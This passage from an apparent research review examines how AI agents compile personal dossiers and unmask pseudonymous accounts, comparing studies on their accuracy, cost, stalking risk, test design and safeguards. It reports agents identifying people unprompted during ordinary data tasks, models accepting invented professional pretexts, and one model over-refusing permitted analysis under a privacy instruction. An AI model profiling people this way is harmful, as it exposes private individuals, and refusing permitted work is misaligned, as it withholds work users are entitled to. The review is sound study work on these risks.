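The investigators were at a disadvantage because they had to work online. On a normal job, they could also visit places, interview witnesses such as neighbours, and use more offline sources, such as court files that nobody has scanned. These methods would probably have raised both their score and their bill, since half a day spent visiting a house costs as much as the whole online search. The restriction therefore casts more doubt on the agent's lead in accuracy than on its lead in cost.

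The investigators also stopped after about four hours. The agent gained 23 percentage points when its budget rose from $16 to $70, and people might also find more if they had four times as long.

Seven people are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if the 88 answers were independent, chance could move the agent's 78% by about nine points either way. The true margin is wider because all dozen questions about a volunteer are harder to answer if that person has left little online. The score also counts only correct answers, so the remaining 22% could be blanks or false statements, which have very different consequences for the person.

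Not just anyone can buy such an investigation for $16. 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues withheld the details of their agent because of the risk of misuse, so someone who wanted to copy it would first have to build their own. That would be expensive for a single target, but the expense per target would be small if they investigated ten thousand people.

### What the dossiers contained

In the second part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers. It started with each person's name and enough information to tell them apart from others with the same name. It searched social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search leaked data. "Sources that anyone can query" therefore include information the volunteers never chose to publish.

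The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine of the volunteers read their dossiers in full and filled in a questionnaire. They rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the information could cause serious harm to themselves or people close to them. About 80% saw at least one fact they considered extremely hard to find, and the median volunteer was surprised by 11 findings.

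The agent had to infer some of these findings because they were not written down anywhere. It reconstructed the dates of one volunteer's relationships and showed that two overlapped, which the volunteer had thought was well hidden. It worked out another's home address from the name of the family's email domain. It linked a third to a parent, although neither had written publicly about being related. It also inferred time zones from the records that programmers leave when they save changes to their code. People who search for their own name to check what is public would miss most of this, because they would see the separate facts but not the conclusions. In other cases the agent relied on posts by relatives or acquaintances, which the volunteers could not have deleted themselves.

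Paleka and colleagues note that European judges, like the U.S. Supreme Court in 1989, have treated combining public facts as a threat to privacy. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to stop showing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt in its search results.

The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable file. Another 12% doubted that a specialist could have compiled such a detailed file at all. Thirty hours at the investigators' rates would cost about $2,200, or 22 times as much as the agent. This is weaker evidence than the direct comparison, because the volunteers were guessing how long it takes to do a job that most people have never done. Their estimate may also partly reflect the length of the files, since just writing 12,800 words takes many hours.

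The proportion who saw a risk of serious harm (27%) may not be typical either. People with a dangerous secret have good reason not to volunteer for such a study, and about 50 of the volunteers did not complete the questionnaire.

### Mistakes in the files

About 97% of the volunteers who rated their dossier found at least one error in it. In a detailed check of the dossiers on 20 people, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted.

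These two results are compatible because a long file gives the agent many chances to be wrong. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, a file with *n* claims has a 1 − 0.97ⁿ chance of containing at least one false claim. That chance reaches 97% at about 115 claims, and a file of 12,800 words can easily contain more.

Some mistakes were harmless, as when the agent presented a Facebook account that a family had opened for its cat as the volunteer's sister. In another dossier, it wrongly accused the volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said such an accusation could destroy a career. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false claims assessed could have done serious harm. A hypothetical file with 300 claims would contain about nine false ones, of which about one, on average, could do serious harm.

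*Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, by Lin, Pi and colleagues, describes how such errors arise. (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is investigation based on publicly available information.) A web page may list a job that the person has since left, two people may share a name, or one website may repeat another's mistake. Their program resolves contradictions partly by preferring the version that several independent sources support. This removes an error that appears in only one source, but it can fail when several websites have copied a wrong date from another, because the copies look like independent confirmation.

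A false claim is more dangerous in an otherwise accurate file. If 3% of the claims are false, a reader who checks five at random will find all five true about 86% of the time. The reader will then reasonably trust the rest of the file, including the false claims.

Suppose a hospital considering the invented nurse for a job has an agent compile a dossier on her. The dossier correctly gives her training, last ward, town and greyhound's name. It also states that a regulator once disciplined her for mistakes with medicines, but that happened to another nurse with the same name. The hospital would probably have been suspicious of this accusation in an anonymous letter, but the correct details around it make it look carefully researched. The hospital hires someone else, and the nurse cannot correct the mistake because she never learns that the dossier exists.

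Accusations based on missing evidence are also hard to answer. An agent that finds no mention of a prize may conclude that the person claiming it made it up, when the organisers never put the list of winners online. The person can disprove the accusation only if somebody asks for a certificate and they can produce one.

### A cheaper agent

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a much cheaper agent, IcebergExplorer. It starts with a person's name and main affiliation, such as a university. In each round, it searches the web, discards results that look irrelevant and checks whether the remaining pages are about the right person. It then adds new facts to the profile, updates old ones and deletes any that the new evidence contradicts. Finally, it looks for conclusions it can draw only by combining sources, and for gaps to fill in the next round.

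Chen and colleagues first tested the agent on 30 consenting researchers, all first authors at a computer science conference, and checked every fact by hand. They also tested ordinary chatbots and human experts.

| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Share of facts correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
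| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o with search | 8 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o without search | 4 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

GPT-4o got nothing right from memory, even though these people had published papers. With search and reasoning, it was as accurate as IcebergExplorer but stopped after nine facts. The repeated rounds of searching therefore mainly increased the number of facts, from nine to 70.

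Chen and colleagues conclude that their agent surpasses human experts. Every version of the agent in the table found far more facts than the experts did, but the experts made no mistakes and spent only 18 minutes on each person, or about 70 seconds per fact. The experiment does not show how much the experts would have found in the four hours that Paleka and colleagues' investigators took.

In a second test, 30 volunteers with varied ages and occupations checked the facts the agent found about them. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found an average of 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. Only 70% of the web addresses it gave passed the same check, so a reader often could not have verified a profile by following its links.

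Chen and colleagues' results show that an agent can profile a named person cheaply and fairly accurately. They summarise the results as more than 90% accuracy in under ten minutes for less than $3, but no single row of their table supports all three numbers. The $3 figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes on average, while the runs that took less than ten minutes used OpenAI's models.

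The researchers also tested whether the profiles could make messages more persuasive, which would matter to a fraudster. A model wrote job offers, product suggestions and headlines for each volunteer, half of them using the profile. The volunteers chose the most attractive ones without knowing which had used it. When the alternatives used no knowledge of the person, 87 to 90% of the volunteers' choices were based on the profile. The share fell to 70 to 80% when the alternatives came from a model that could search and reason, so a simple search already provides part of the benefit.

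### Why the accuracy figures are not comparable

The researchers measured different things in these studies, so the results of 78%, 92% and 95% don't show how accurate the agents are overall or which one is best.

| Study | Subjects | What counted as accurate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues, questions | 7 volunteers | A correct answer to a question chosen in advance | 78% of questions |
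| Paleka and colleagues, dossiers | 20 volunteers | A true claim in the finished file | About 95% true, 3% false, 2% undecided |
| Chen and colleagues, first test | 30 conference authors | A fact that the researchers could confirm | 79 to 93%, depending on the OpenAI or Google model |
| Chen and colleagues, second test | 30 volunteers | A fact that the subject confirmed | 92% |
| AutoProfiler | 250 Reddit users | An inference that two researchers accepted | Rose with the program's confidence |
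| Lin and colleagues | The researchers themselves | No numerical score | Qualitative findings only |

The 78% resembles recall, because Paleka and colleagues fixed the questions in advance and the agent lost marks for everything it failed to find. The 92% resembles precision, because Chen and colleagues scored only the facts their agent chose to report. An agent that listed ten easy facts and stopped could be 100% accurate by Chen and colleagues' measure and still fail most of the 88 questions. The human experts in the first test similarly reported 15 facts and made no errors.

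The facts also differed in difficulty. Chen and colleagues' agent mostly found people's achievements and their online accounts and pages, and many of its sources were university and academic websites, while Paleka and colleagues asked about relationships and homes. An average can hide such differences. In Chen and colleagues' first test, the GPT-4.1 version's accuracy ranged from 21% for one category of facts to 100% for two others.

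Another difference is who judged the answers. The same GPT-4.1 agent scored 79% when researchers checked facts about conference authors and 92% when volunteers checked facts about themselves. Part of the gain may come from profiling different people. But volunteers can also confirm true statements that an outsider can't verify, and may be more willing to accept a vague statement that is roughly right.

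*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* tests AutoProfiler, a system that infers personal attributes from pseudonymous posts without searching the web. The test covered 250 Reddit users, who had each posted about 857 times on average. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 inferences made with GPT-4 and counted one as correct only if both agreed. They agreed with every inference that AutoProfiler had rated above 3 on a five-point confidence scale, but they did not know who the users were.

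That result shows only that the inferences were reasonable readings of the posts. If someone on Reddit pretended to be a surgeon, "surgeon" would count as correct. The researchers also tested AutoProfiler on 220 Twitter users whose details they could compare with public information, and on 300 invented users whose details were known from the start. Those tests check the inferences against more reliable answers, but they still don't measure how well an agent can find facts about a named person on the web. AutoProfiler was also more than 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper than human profilers at inferring attributes. That doesn't mean it has a bigger advantage over humans than Paleka and colleagues' agent does, because the people in the two comparisons were doing different jobs.

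The way researchers count claims affects the measured accuracy. "She trained in Leeds from 2004 to 2007" could be one claim or three. If only the end year is wrong, the sentence is 0% accurate when counted as one claim and 67% accurate when counted as three.

Lin and colleagues avoided these problems by not reporting a rate. They profiled only members of their own team, used public material that those members controlled, and did not let the program infer sensitive facts. Their study shows how a program can assemble a profile from a name, but not how often it would succeed with other people.

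### What a stalker would still need

Many of the facts in a dossier would be useless to a former partner who lived with the victim for years, because he would already know her relatives, her past relationships and where she went to school. An agent could answer 78% of the questions about her without telling him anything new. If she has left, he may want only her new address, and a high average score does not show whether the agent would find it.

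Paleka and colleagues' agent found home addresses, including one that the volunteer thought was not recorded anywhere online. But the volunteers were not hiding from anyone, and someone who stays in one place may leave traces of the same address for many years. A person who moved last month has left many traces of the old address and few of the new one. An agent that picks the best-supported answer may confidently give the old address, and the people who live there now could receive an unwelcome visit.

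A home address also does not show where someone is now, and a published location helps a stalker only if the agent reads it before it is out of date. None of these studies measured how old an agent's latest information about a person was.

Chen and colleagues have come closest to measuring routines, with a single case. One volunteer had a public hobby account with many posts that showed a place and time. From these, the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of income. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, since no single post had revealed it.

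One case cannot show how often this would work, and it would probably fail with people who do not tag their posts with a location. A proper measurement would also have to account for how predictable most people are. Anyone can guess that an office worker will be at work on Tuesday morning and at home that night, so an agent adds to the danger only if it predicts something less obvious, such as an evening class the person attends alone.

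No published test covers searching for someone who has moved to escape a former partner. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker is a stranger who starts with a name and an affiliation. A former partner knows much more, including the victim's old nicknames, close friends, hobbies and writing style, and each of these could help an agent recognise her under a new name. But she may also have closed her accounts, changed her name and asked her family not to post about her. The published results could therefore underestimate or overestimate how easily an agent could find her.

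How well the invented nurse's precautions work depends partly on other people. Suppose she leaves a violent partner and stops posting, but her sister later shares a picture of the greyhound in an unfamiliar garden, without mentioning her. The former partner would recognise the dog, though a stranger would not, and could ask an agent where the garden is. Planting false clues might not protect her either. When one of Paleka and colleagues' volunteers tried it, an agent noticed the deception.

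A stalker also needs to succeed only once. He can pay for a hundred attempts against one person and check the most promising addresses himself, so an error rate that would make an agent useless for profiling a whole city might not stop him. To measure this danger, researchers would need to know how often an agent finds people who are hiding from someone who knows them well. Volunteers who have nothing to fear are a poor substitute, but testing people who really are in hiding could put them at risk, because a successful test would record their new address.

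## How can these abilities be tested without harming anyone?

Researchers can safely test agents on volunteers, on invented people, and on people who have publicly said which accounts are theirs. Few of the real people in these groups are trying hard to stay hidden, so the results may not apply to people who are.

To score an agent's answer, researchers need to know the right name. If an account's owner has kept their name secret, trying to find it out can do harm. Suppose an agent links the invented nurse's posts about depression to a particular woman. If the researchers wrote to ask her whether the account is hers, they would either expose her or show her somebody else's posts. Lermen and colleagues note that the anonymity that makes the problem worth studying also makes correct answers hard to collect. For ethical reasons, they did not run their agent on any truly pseudonymous accounts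 from Hacker News or Reddit.

### Five sources of correct answers

| Source of the answers | Example | What it measures well | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly linked profiles with the links removed | Lermen and colleagues, 338 Hacker News users | The whole search, from posts to a name on the real web | Too easy, because the owners were not hiding |
| One person's history split in two | Lermen and colleagues, 5,000 Reddit users | Error rates across thousands of accounts | Usually too easy, because the halves are alike |
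| Consenting volunteers | Paleka and colleagues, about 140 dossiers | Private facts that no outsider could check | Probably too easy, because people with much to hide rarely volunteer |
| Invented people or records | Ko and colleagues, paired tables | How the type of clue or request changes the result | Too easy if no two people are alike |
| Old data releases checked by hand | Ko and colleagues, 40 AOL search histories | Whether real people who never took part are identifiable | Too easy if researchers pick rich histories, too hard if old web pages have gone |

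Researchers who remove the links from a profile also have to decide which other details to remove. Lermen and colleagues deleted a detail if searching for it would lead straight to the account's owner, and kept it otherwise. They kept a colleague's name, for example, because searching for it leads to the colleague. If they had also deleted employers, recall would probably have fallen, even though the agent would have been just as capable.

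Public links can also be incomplete. In the LinkedIn test, eight LinkedIn pages had links from more than one Hacker News account, and Lermen and colleagues found four more accounts that seemed to belong to people in the test. If they had missed these, they might have counted correct matches as errors. Even a few such mistakes can noticeably change recall at 99% precision.

Splitting people's histories in two gives researchers thousands of pairs they know belong to the same person, without learning anyone's name. But the nurse discusses her greyhound in one account and her depression in another. Splitting her combined history by date would put both subjects in both halves, making the halves easier to match than her real accounts. Splitting by forum, as in the film experiment, better reflects how people separate their accounts. Lermen and colleagues' split by date also required at least 100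 comments in each half, which excludes people who open an account to ask one embarrassing question.

Volunteers can confirm facts that nobody else knows, but the results depend on who is chosen. Chen and colleagues chose researchers for their first test because so much accurate information about academics is available online. They call this a "worst-case" environment for privacy. Testing researchers therefore shows roughly the most that an agent can find, but gives little idea of what it would find about people with less information online.

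With invented people, researchers can publish all the data and repeat the test with different instructions. Ko and colleagues did this in InferLink, a set of paired tables in which exactly one person appears in both. They left out people who closely resemble each other, which makes the task easier than it would be with many real records. Invented people also have no traces on the web, so an open-web test needs some real information to find. Wen and Li met this need by basing invented interviews on real people with public pages.

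Old releases describe real people who never expected to be studied, but researchers can confirm a name only if public evidence supports it. They can therefore count confirmed names, as Ko and colleagues did, but cannot calculate a success rate. This method is also the hardest to defend ethically, because whenever it succeeds, the researchers learn the name of someone who never agreed to take part.

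Sometimes an institution already knows who the people are and can score the guesses itself. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court did this for Nyffenegger and colleagues' test on anonymised rulings. A social media company that knows its users' real names could do the same for pseudonymous accounts. It would need the users' consent and would have to keep the agent's guesses from staff who aren't scoring them.

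### The web, the starting information and the budget

On the live web, an agent works under the same conditions as a real attacker's agent and can find pages published the day before. But the web changes, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Searching for a volunteer's nickname together with their home town also gives that combination to a search company outside the study, which may keep a record of it. The agent might also contact someone unless the researchers prevent it.

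A frozen copy of selected pages avoids these problems and gives every model the same evidence. Nyffenegger and colleagues did this on a small scale by giving models a set of newspaper articles to search. However, whoever selects the pages has already done much of the searching, and the agent cannot find a source the researchers hadn't thought of. A reasonable compromise is to use the live web and save every page the agent opens, so that others can check how it reached its answer.

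Researchers also choose what the agent knows at the start. A name and an affiliation are enough to test an attack by a stranger, but a test of what a former partner could do should add what the partner would already know. If the agent receives a summary of someone's posts, as in the Hacker News test, the score depends partly on which details the summary kept. Instructions that imply an answer exists may also lead the agent to guess when it should abstain.

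A test with one budget shows only how well an agent performs at that budget. Paleka and colleagues' agent, for example, matched the investigators on a small budget and outperformed them on a larger one. An attacker can also run an agent repeatedly. If each run has an independent 20% chance of finding the person, five runs have a 67% chance of producing the right name at least once. The attacker still has to tell the right name from the wrong ones, so researchers should record the agent's confidence in each answer.

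### Comparing agents with people

For a fair comparison, the agent and the people it is compared with need the same targets, questions, sources and time limit. Researchers can compare the agent with professional investigators to learn whether it could replace paid work, or with amateurs to learn how much it would add to what a jealous former partner could do alone. The comparison with amateurs is more relevant to stalking.

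Because Paleka and colleagues' investigators could use AI services, the study does not show how well they would have done without AI. To measure the difference, researchers could randomly assign some investigators to work with AI and others to work without it. If the same investigators did both, they would need different targets each time, because they would remember their first attempt. The people scoring the answers should not know which ones came from an agent, since a long, confident report can make a weak answer look better.

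### Targets with no match

If every target has a match, an agent loses little by guessing, so researchers need to include some targets for whom the only correct response is to give no name. In a fixed-pool test, they can leave the match out of the pool, as Lermen and colleagues did for 5,000 Reddit histories.

Researchers cannot remove a person from the open web to see whether an agent still names someone, so they have to write profiles that fit nobody. They might combine one volunteer's job with another's town and a third's hobbies. They should check that no real person fits the profile, because the agent could otherwise attach invented posts to a stranger. They can use the share of these profiles for which the agent names someone to estimate its precision in a population where most people are impossible to find.

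### Single claims or whole files

A reader can rate a whole dossier or check each claim in it. Paleka and colleagues did both, and found that volunteers gave high ratings to dossiers that nearly always contained an error. An overall rating shows whether a dossier is broadly accurate, but it can miss a single very damaging falsehood.

Lin and colleagues point to FActScore for checking claims. This published method breaks a long text into small factual statements and calculates the share that a trusted source supports. They also cite evidence that models often give web addresses that do not support the statements attached to them, so a grader has to open and read each page.

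FActScore's percentage gives every statement the same weight, so a wrong graduation year counts as much as a false claim of a criminal conviction. Researchers should also report how many of the false claims could do serious harm. Volunteers are usually the best judges of facts about themselves, though they may deny a true claim that embarrasses them.

### Checking for memorised answers

An agent may already know the answer from its training data and only appear to find it by searching. The simplest check is to repeat the test without web search. When Chen and colleagues did this with their 30 academics, DeepSeek V3 gave about three facts per person, and none were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer for 70% of the people, and about 7% of the facts it gave for the other nine or so were correct. Memory therefore explains very little of what Chen and colleagues' agent found, though it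 played a larger part in Wen and Li's test with newer models.

Subtracting a model's score without search from its score with search gives only a rough estimate of what searching adds, because a model that vaguely remembers someone can use that memory to choose a better search.

Lermen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 matched more people when it reasoned for longer, which is only weak evidence against memorisation. In the LinkedIn test, more reasoning raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision, but made little difference at 90% precision, where recall was 55.0% with less reasoning and 54.2% with more. Longer reasoning can also help a model remember, as it did when Claude Fable 5.2 named authors without web search.

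A stronger check for whether an agent is relying on memory uses posts and pages that appeared after the model's training data ended. Researchers can also plant a new fact online, because an agent that mentions it must have found it there. According to 爱范儿, the volunteer who planted false clues for Paleka and colleagues' agent thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements and changed a birth year, a home town and the dates of an internship on online profiles. The agent used only 5% more of its budget because of the invented girlfriend.

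Lermen and colleagues point out that accounts are no safer if a model recognises them from its training data. Researchers should therefore count answers from memory when measuring how exposed existing accounts are, but exclude them when measuring how well an agent searches.

### Review boards, consent and relatives

Universities usually require an ethics board to approve research on people. ETH Zurich's board approved Lermen and colleagues' study. Ko and colleagues had approval for research on records that existed before their study. Such approval does not mean that anyone asked the people in the AOL logs for permission.

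Other testers may have no ethics review board. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a study of AI agents in group chats, was conducted by company researchers and did not need a board's approval. It followed the Association of Internet Researchers' ethical guidelines instead and used messages only from people who gave recorded consent.

A board's approval also does not guarantee that researchers will follow the plan. The AI Incident Database's *University of Zurich researchers* page describes a 2025 experiment on a Reddit debating forum. The researchers reportedly posted comments without disclosing that AI had written them, profiled users without permission and departed from their approved protocol.

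Volunteers for a dossier study cannot know exactly what they are agreeing to, because the agent may find things they have forgotten or never knew were public. One safeguard is to let volunteers read their own file before the researchers do, and withdraw if they choose.

This does not protect other people in the file. Antipov reports that one of Paleka and colleagues' dossiers mentioned a relative who had been in a psychiatric institution. The volunteer had agreed to the investigation, but the relative may not have. The group-chat researchers could ask everyone beforehand because they knew who was in the chat, but researchers who send an agent to investigate someone do not know whose secrets it will find. Asking a relative for consent afterwards would reveal that strangers had learned the secret.

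Lin and colleagues reduced this problem by using only public material that members of their own team controlled. But a test limited to such material cannot measure what relatives' posts reveal about someone. A study that needs to measure this can ask narrow questions, such as how many siblings the volunteer has. Software can then delete everything else about other people before the researchers read the answers.

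### Deleting results and withholding methods

Someone who steals a dossier from a university can do as much harm with it as someone who compiled it. Deleting the files soon after scoring reduces this risk but makes the results harder to check. Lin and colleagues' program keeps the pages and raw search results behind each claim, so readers can see whether a mistake came from the source or from how the program handled it.

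Researchers can keep this evidence encrypted until they have settled any disputes about scoring, and then delete everything except the scores. They cannot delete copies held by a search company or an AI developer, so before the test begins they should find out how long these companies keep data.

Research groups differ in how much they publish about their methods. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, the code for their four-stage program and the processed profiles, but published some of the program's prompts. Ko and colleagues published the code for InferLink, in which all the people are invented. For the AOL cases, they left out any evidence that could help a reader identify someone.

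Withholding a method protects people only from attackers who could not easily build it themselves. Lermen and colleagues defend publishing their results by arguing that any moderately sophisticated actor can already use existing models to do what they did. If so, keeping the code secret mainly stops less skilled attackers, which is still useful because a former partner with a grudge may have no technical skills.

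Secrecy also prevents other researchers from running Lermen and colleagues' agent with a newer model to see whether the danger has grown. The case for secrecy is strongest for the profiles, because nobody can take back personal data after releasing it. It is weaker for the code, which a research group could share with trusted colleagues. It is weakest for the models' names and versions, the test dates, the budgets and the number of refusals. These would help an attacker very little, and readers need them to compare results.

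### An example of a test

Suppose a research group wants to know how often one agent can name the owner of a pseudonymous account. It recruits 100 adults who keep such an account separate from their real name and have at least one public page under their real name. It excludes anyone who is hiding from a particular person. The volunteers prove to a custodian that they own their accounts, and the custodian keeps their names from everyone else in the group.

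The custodian has a language model summarise each volunteer's posts and remove direct identifiers. The custodian then adds 100 invented profiles that fit nobody and shuffles all 200. The agent uses a stated model version and searches the live web, with limits of one hour and $5 per profile. Its instructions include a warning that some profiles have no findable owner. A second run without search tests whether the agent can identify people from memory.

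Ten professional investigators each receive 20 of the same profiles, with the same search tools, instructions and time limit. At $72 an hour, the rate Paleka and colleagues' investigators charged, the ten investigators' work costs $14,400, compared with at most $1,000 for the agent's run with search. The custodian scores the answers without knowing who gave them, then deletes the names and search records after 30 days.

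The results might look like this:

| | Real accounts: right name | Wrong name | No name | Invented profiles: named someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 60 of 100 | 8 | 32 | 4 of 100 |
| Investigators | 45 of 100 | 5 | 50 | 2 of 100 |

The agent's recall is 60%. A rough 95% confidence interval is:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

This gives a range of about 50 to 70%. The Wilson method, which Lermen and colleagues use because it works better for small samples and extreme percentages, gives 50 to 69%. Both ranges account only for random variation in which 100 people took part. They do not correct for the possibility that volunteers are easier to find than other people.

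The group could conclude that this agent, given $5 and an hour per account, can name roughly 50% to 70% of people like these volunteers. If the agent also named nine of the 60 without search, the group could exclude those nine. The agent would then have found 51 of the remaining 91, or 56%, so memory would not explain most of its success.

The group could also conclude that the agent probably did better than these investigators. Suppose both found the same 35 people, the agent alone found another 25, and the investigators alone found another 10. The agent's lead would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 26. The true uncertainty is larger, because one unusually weak investigator would affect 20 profiles. The result would apply only to an hour of online research.

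The test would be much less informative about an entire platform. The agent named someone for four of the 100 invented profiles, but its true error rate on such profiles could plausibly be from 1.6 to 9.8%. If one account in ten on the platform had a findable owner, about 58% of the names the agent gave would be right, but the plausible range is 38 to 73%, so the group could not tell whether most of the names would be right.

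The group recruited only people with a public page, so it also could not conclude that the agent would identify 60% of pseudonymous accounts in general. It could not say anything precise about people in hiding either, because it turned them away. If a later model identified 65 people in a new sample of 100, chance could easily explain the difference. Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 370 volunteers.

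## When do agents refuse, and what other safeguards exist?

In the most controlled test so far, three language models refused at most 12% of requests to find a named person in anonymised records. Adding a privacy instruction stopped nearly all identification by two of the models, but people who build their own agents can leave it out. Other safeguards, such as monitoring by AI companies and limits on automated access to websites, also have gaps.

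### Telling a refusal from a failure

A success rate does not show why an agent failed to identify someone. The agent may have refused, abstained for lack of evidence, named the wrong person or used up its allowed steps. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists Anthropic had interviewed. It gave no name for 22 of them, a count that combines refusals and abstentions. iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each* reports that the agent identified nine of the 33, or 27%.

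If the agent tried to identify all 33 scientists and abstained on 22, then 27% is a fair measure of its ability. If it refused all 22, it tried only 11 and got nine right, or 82%. Someone who found a way around the refusals might then identify far more than 27% of the scientists, although the 11 it tried may have been the easiest to find.

A simple formula separates ability from willingness:

Recall = (1 − r) × c

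Here r is the share of identifiable targets for which the agent refuses, and c is the share of the remaining targets that it names correctly. A model that never refuses and names 30% of targets correctly has the same recall, 30%, as a model that refuses 60% of the time and names 75% of the remaining targets correctly. The second model becomes much more dangerous if a user persuades it to stop refusing.

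To measure r, researchers have to read what the agent wrote. Ko and colleagues count a refusal only when the agent explicitly declines on safety grounds, not when it tries and fails. When the reason is unclear, researchers can give the agent more evidence and see whether it answers. Without web access, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer about most of the academics in Chen and colleagues' test, but it compiled long profiles of them when it could search. In most of those cases, it had therefore probably abstained for lack of information rather than refused on safety grounds. Researchers can also give the agent an equally hard search for a building or a company. If it finds those but finds nothing about people, it may be holding back without saying so.

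### Identification that nobody asked for

Ko and colleagues built InferLink to test how an agent's behaviour changes with the wording of a request. It contains 60 pairs of invented tables, each with ten people and nine facts about each person. One table identifies the people and the other is anonymised, and exactly one person appears in both. Five facts are common to both tables, including two rare ones that greatly reduce the number of possible matches. The other four appear in only one table.

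In 20 pairs, the shared facts are personal habits, such as how often a customer asks for refunds. In another 20, they are places and times, such as when an employee starts work or enters a restricted area. The last 20 mix both.

Ko and colleagues used each pair with three different requests, for a total of 180 cases. In one example, the tables contain a shop's purchase history and its anonymous product reviews:

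- The ordinary request is to find out whether customers who write reviews also spend more. It does not ask the agent to identify anyone.
- The open request is to check whether any customer appears in both tables, in order to verify that the reviewers are real buyers.
- The named-target request gives one customer's number, says that the user suspects this customer of boosting ratings, and asks for the matching anonymous record.

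The agents could open files and run code but did not search the web. Ko and colleagues counted an identification if the agent picked out the right person at any point in the conversation. They also recorded whether it completed the task. They then repeated the test with a privacy instruction that told the agent not to match records between the tables, to refuse to identify individuals in the anonymised table, and to offer group statistics instead.

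| Request | Model | Person identified | Identified, with privacy instruction | Task completed | Completed, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 82% | 75% |
| Ordinary | GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 77% |
| Ordinary | Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 97% | 92% |
| Open | o4-mini | 48% | 7% | 73% | 63% |
| Open | GPT-5 | 85% | 0% | 85% | 79% |
| Open | Claude 4.5 | 92% | 7% | 98% | 82% |
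| Named target | o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 77% | 60% |
| Named target | GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 87% | 82% |
| Named target | Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 99% | 45% |

Guessing would explain very little of this, because an agent that chose one person at random from each table would find the right pair once in 100 attempts, or once in ten if the user had already named the target.

The results for the ordinary request show that an agent can identify someone by accident. Suppose a hospital asks an agent whether staff on night shifts use the counselling service more often. The agent might mention in its report that one anonymous client must be the invented nurse. Her manager would then learn, without trying to, that she is in counselling.

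GPT-5 identified people during ordinary requests much less often than Claude 4.5 because it usually answered the question without looking for a match. Refusals and lack of ability do not explain the difference, since no model refused an ordinary request and GPT-5 found 85% of the people when asked to. The ordinary requests invite some matching, because they ask how facts in two tables are related. But most of them did not require identifying anyone, since GPT-5 completed 87% of these tasks while identifying someone in only 13%.

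### How often the models refused

When the user named a target, GPT-5 refused in seven of 60 cases, o4-mini in six and Claude 4.5 in none. Five of GPT-5's refusals came from the 20 pairs with places and times. It refused none of the open requests on those pairs, and made 18 identifications, compared with 13 when the user named a target. Ko and colleagues suggest that combining a named person with locations and times looks more like tracking, which safety training may discourage more strongly, but five refusals are too few to confirm this.

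The refusal counts also show when a low success rate reflects a lack of skill. Given places and times but no named target, o4-mini refused no requests and identified eight of 20 people, so it missed the other 12 because it was unable to identify them.

In one group of 20 cases, Claude 4.5 identified the right person every time but also refused once, so it did both in at least one conversation. A scoring system that allows only one label per conversation would record this as either a safe refusal or a successful identification and miss the other.

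The low refusal rates show that the models usually accepted a plausible professional reason, which a dishonest user could invent. Ko and colleagues required every scenario to describe a realistic workplace task, with an analyst who had a good reason to see both tables. A request to check for fake reviews is much easier to justify than a request for an ex-girlfriend's new address, so the results do not show that these models would help someone who openly wants to hurt a former partner.

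### The cost of a privacy instruction

Over-refusal means declining work that a model should have done. Part of Claude 4.5's drop from 99% to 45% of named-target tasks completed follows directly from its instruction to refuse requests for a particular person's record, which is what the user asked it to find. The drop therefore makes over-refusal look more severe than it was.

GPT-5 obeyed the same instruction with a smaller drop in completed tasks. It identified only 2% of the named targets and still completed 82% of the tasks, five percentage points fewer than without the instruction. Claude 4.5 must therefore have abandoned work that the instruction allowed. Ko and colleagues also conclude that Claude 4.5 refused too much, including legitimate analysis of the two tables together.

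The instruction interfered much less with ordinary requests. Claude 4.5's unrequested identifications fell from 77% to 7%, while its completed tasks fell only from 97% to 92%. A company whose analysts never need to identify anyone could accept that loss, but a fraud department could not use an agent that refuses to say which account belongs to a suspect. The completion score also doesn't measure answer quality, so an agent could pass with a much less useful answer.

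This kind of instruction mainly prevents accidents. A company can build it into a product for its staff or customers, but a stalker who runs an agent through a developer interface or on a private computer writes the instructions himself and can leave this one out.

### Developers' rules on private individuals

AI companies also set rules for all their users. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid compiling, monitoring or profiling other people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. Under its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, models should decline requests for private information about people even if it is online. They may still give generally known facts about public figures if these are unlikely to cause harm, such as an official's office telephone number. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids tracking someone's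 location without consent and collecting private contact details without permission.

These rules are easier to apply to a single sensitive fact, such as a home address, than to a dossier, which may contain nothing that is private by itself. OpenAI released Deep Research, a search agent, in February 2025. Its system card (a developer's report on a model's risks and safety tests) describes the risk that an agent will compile someone's address, interests and family ties from many websites. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests for private information and tested it partly on artificial requests.

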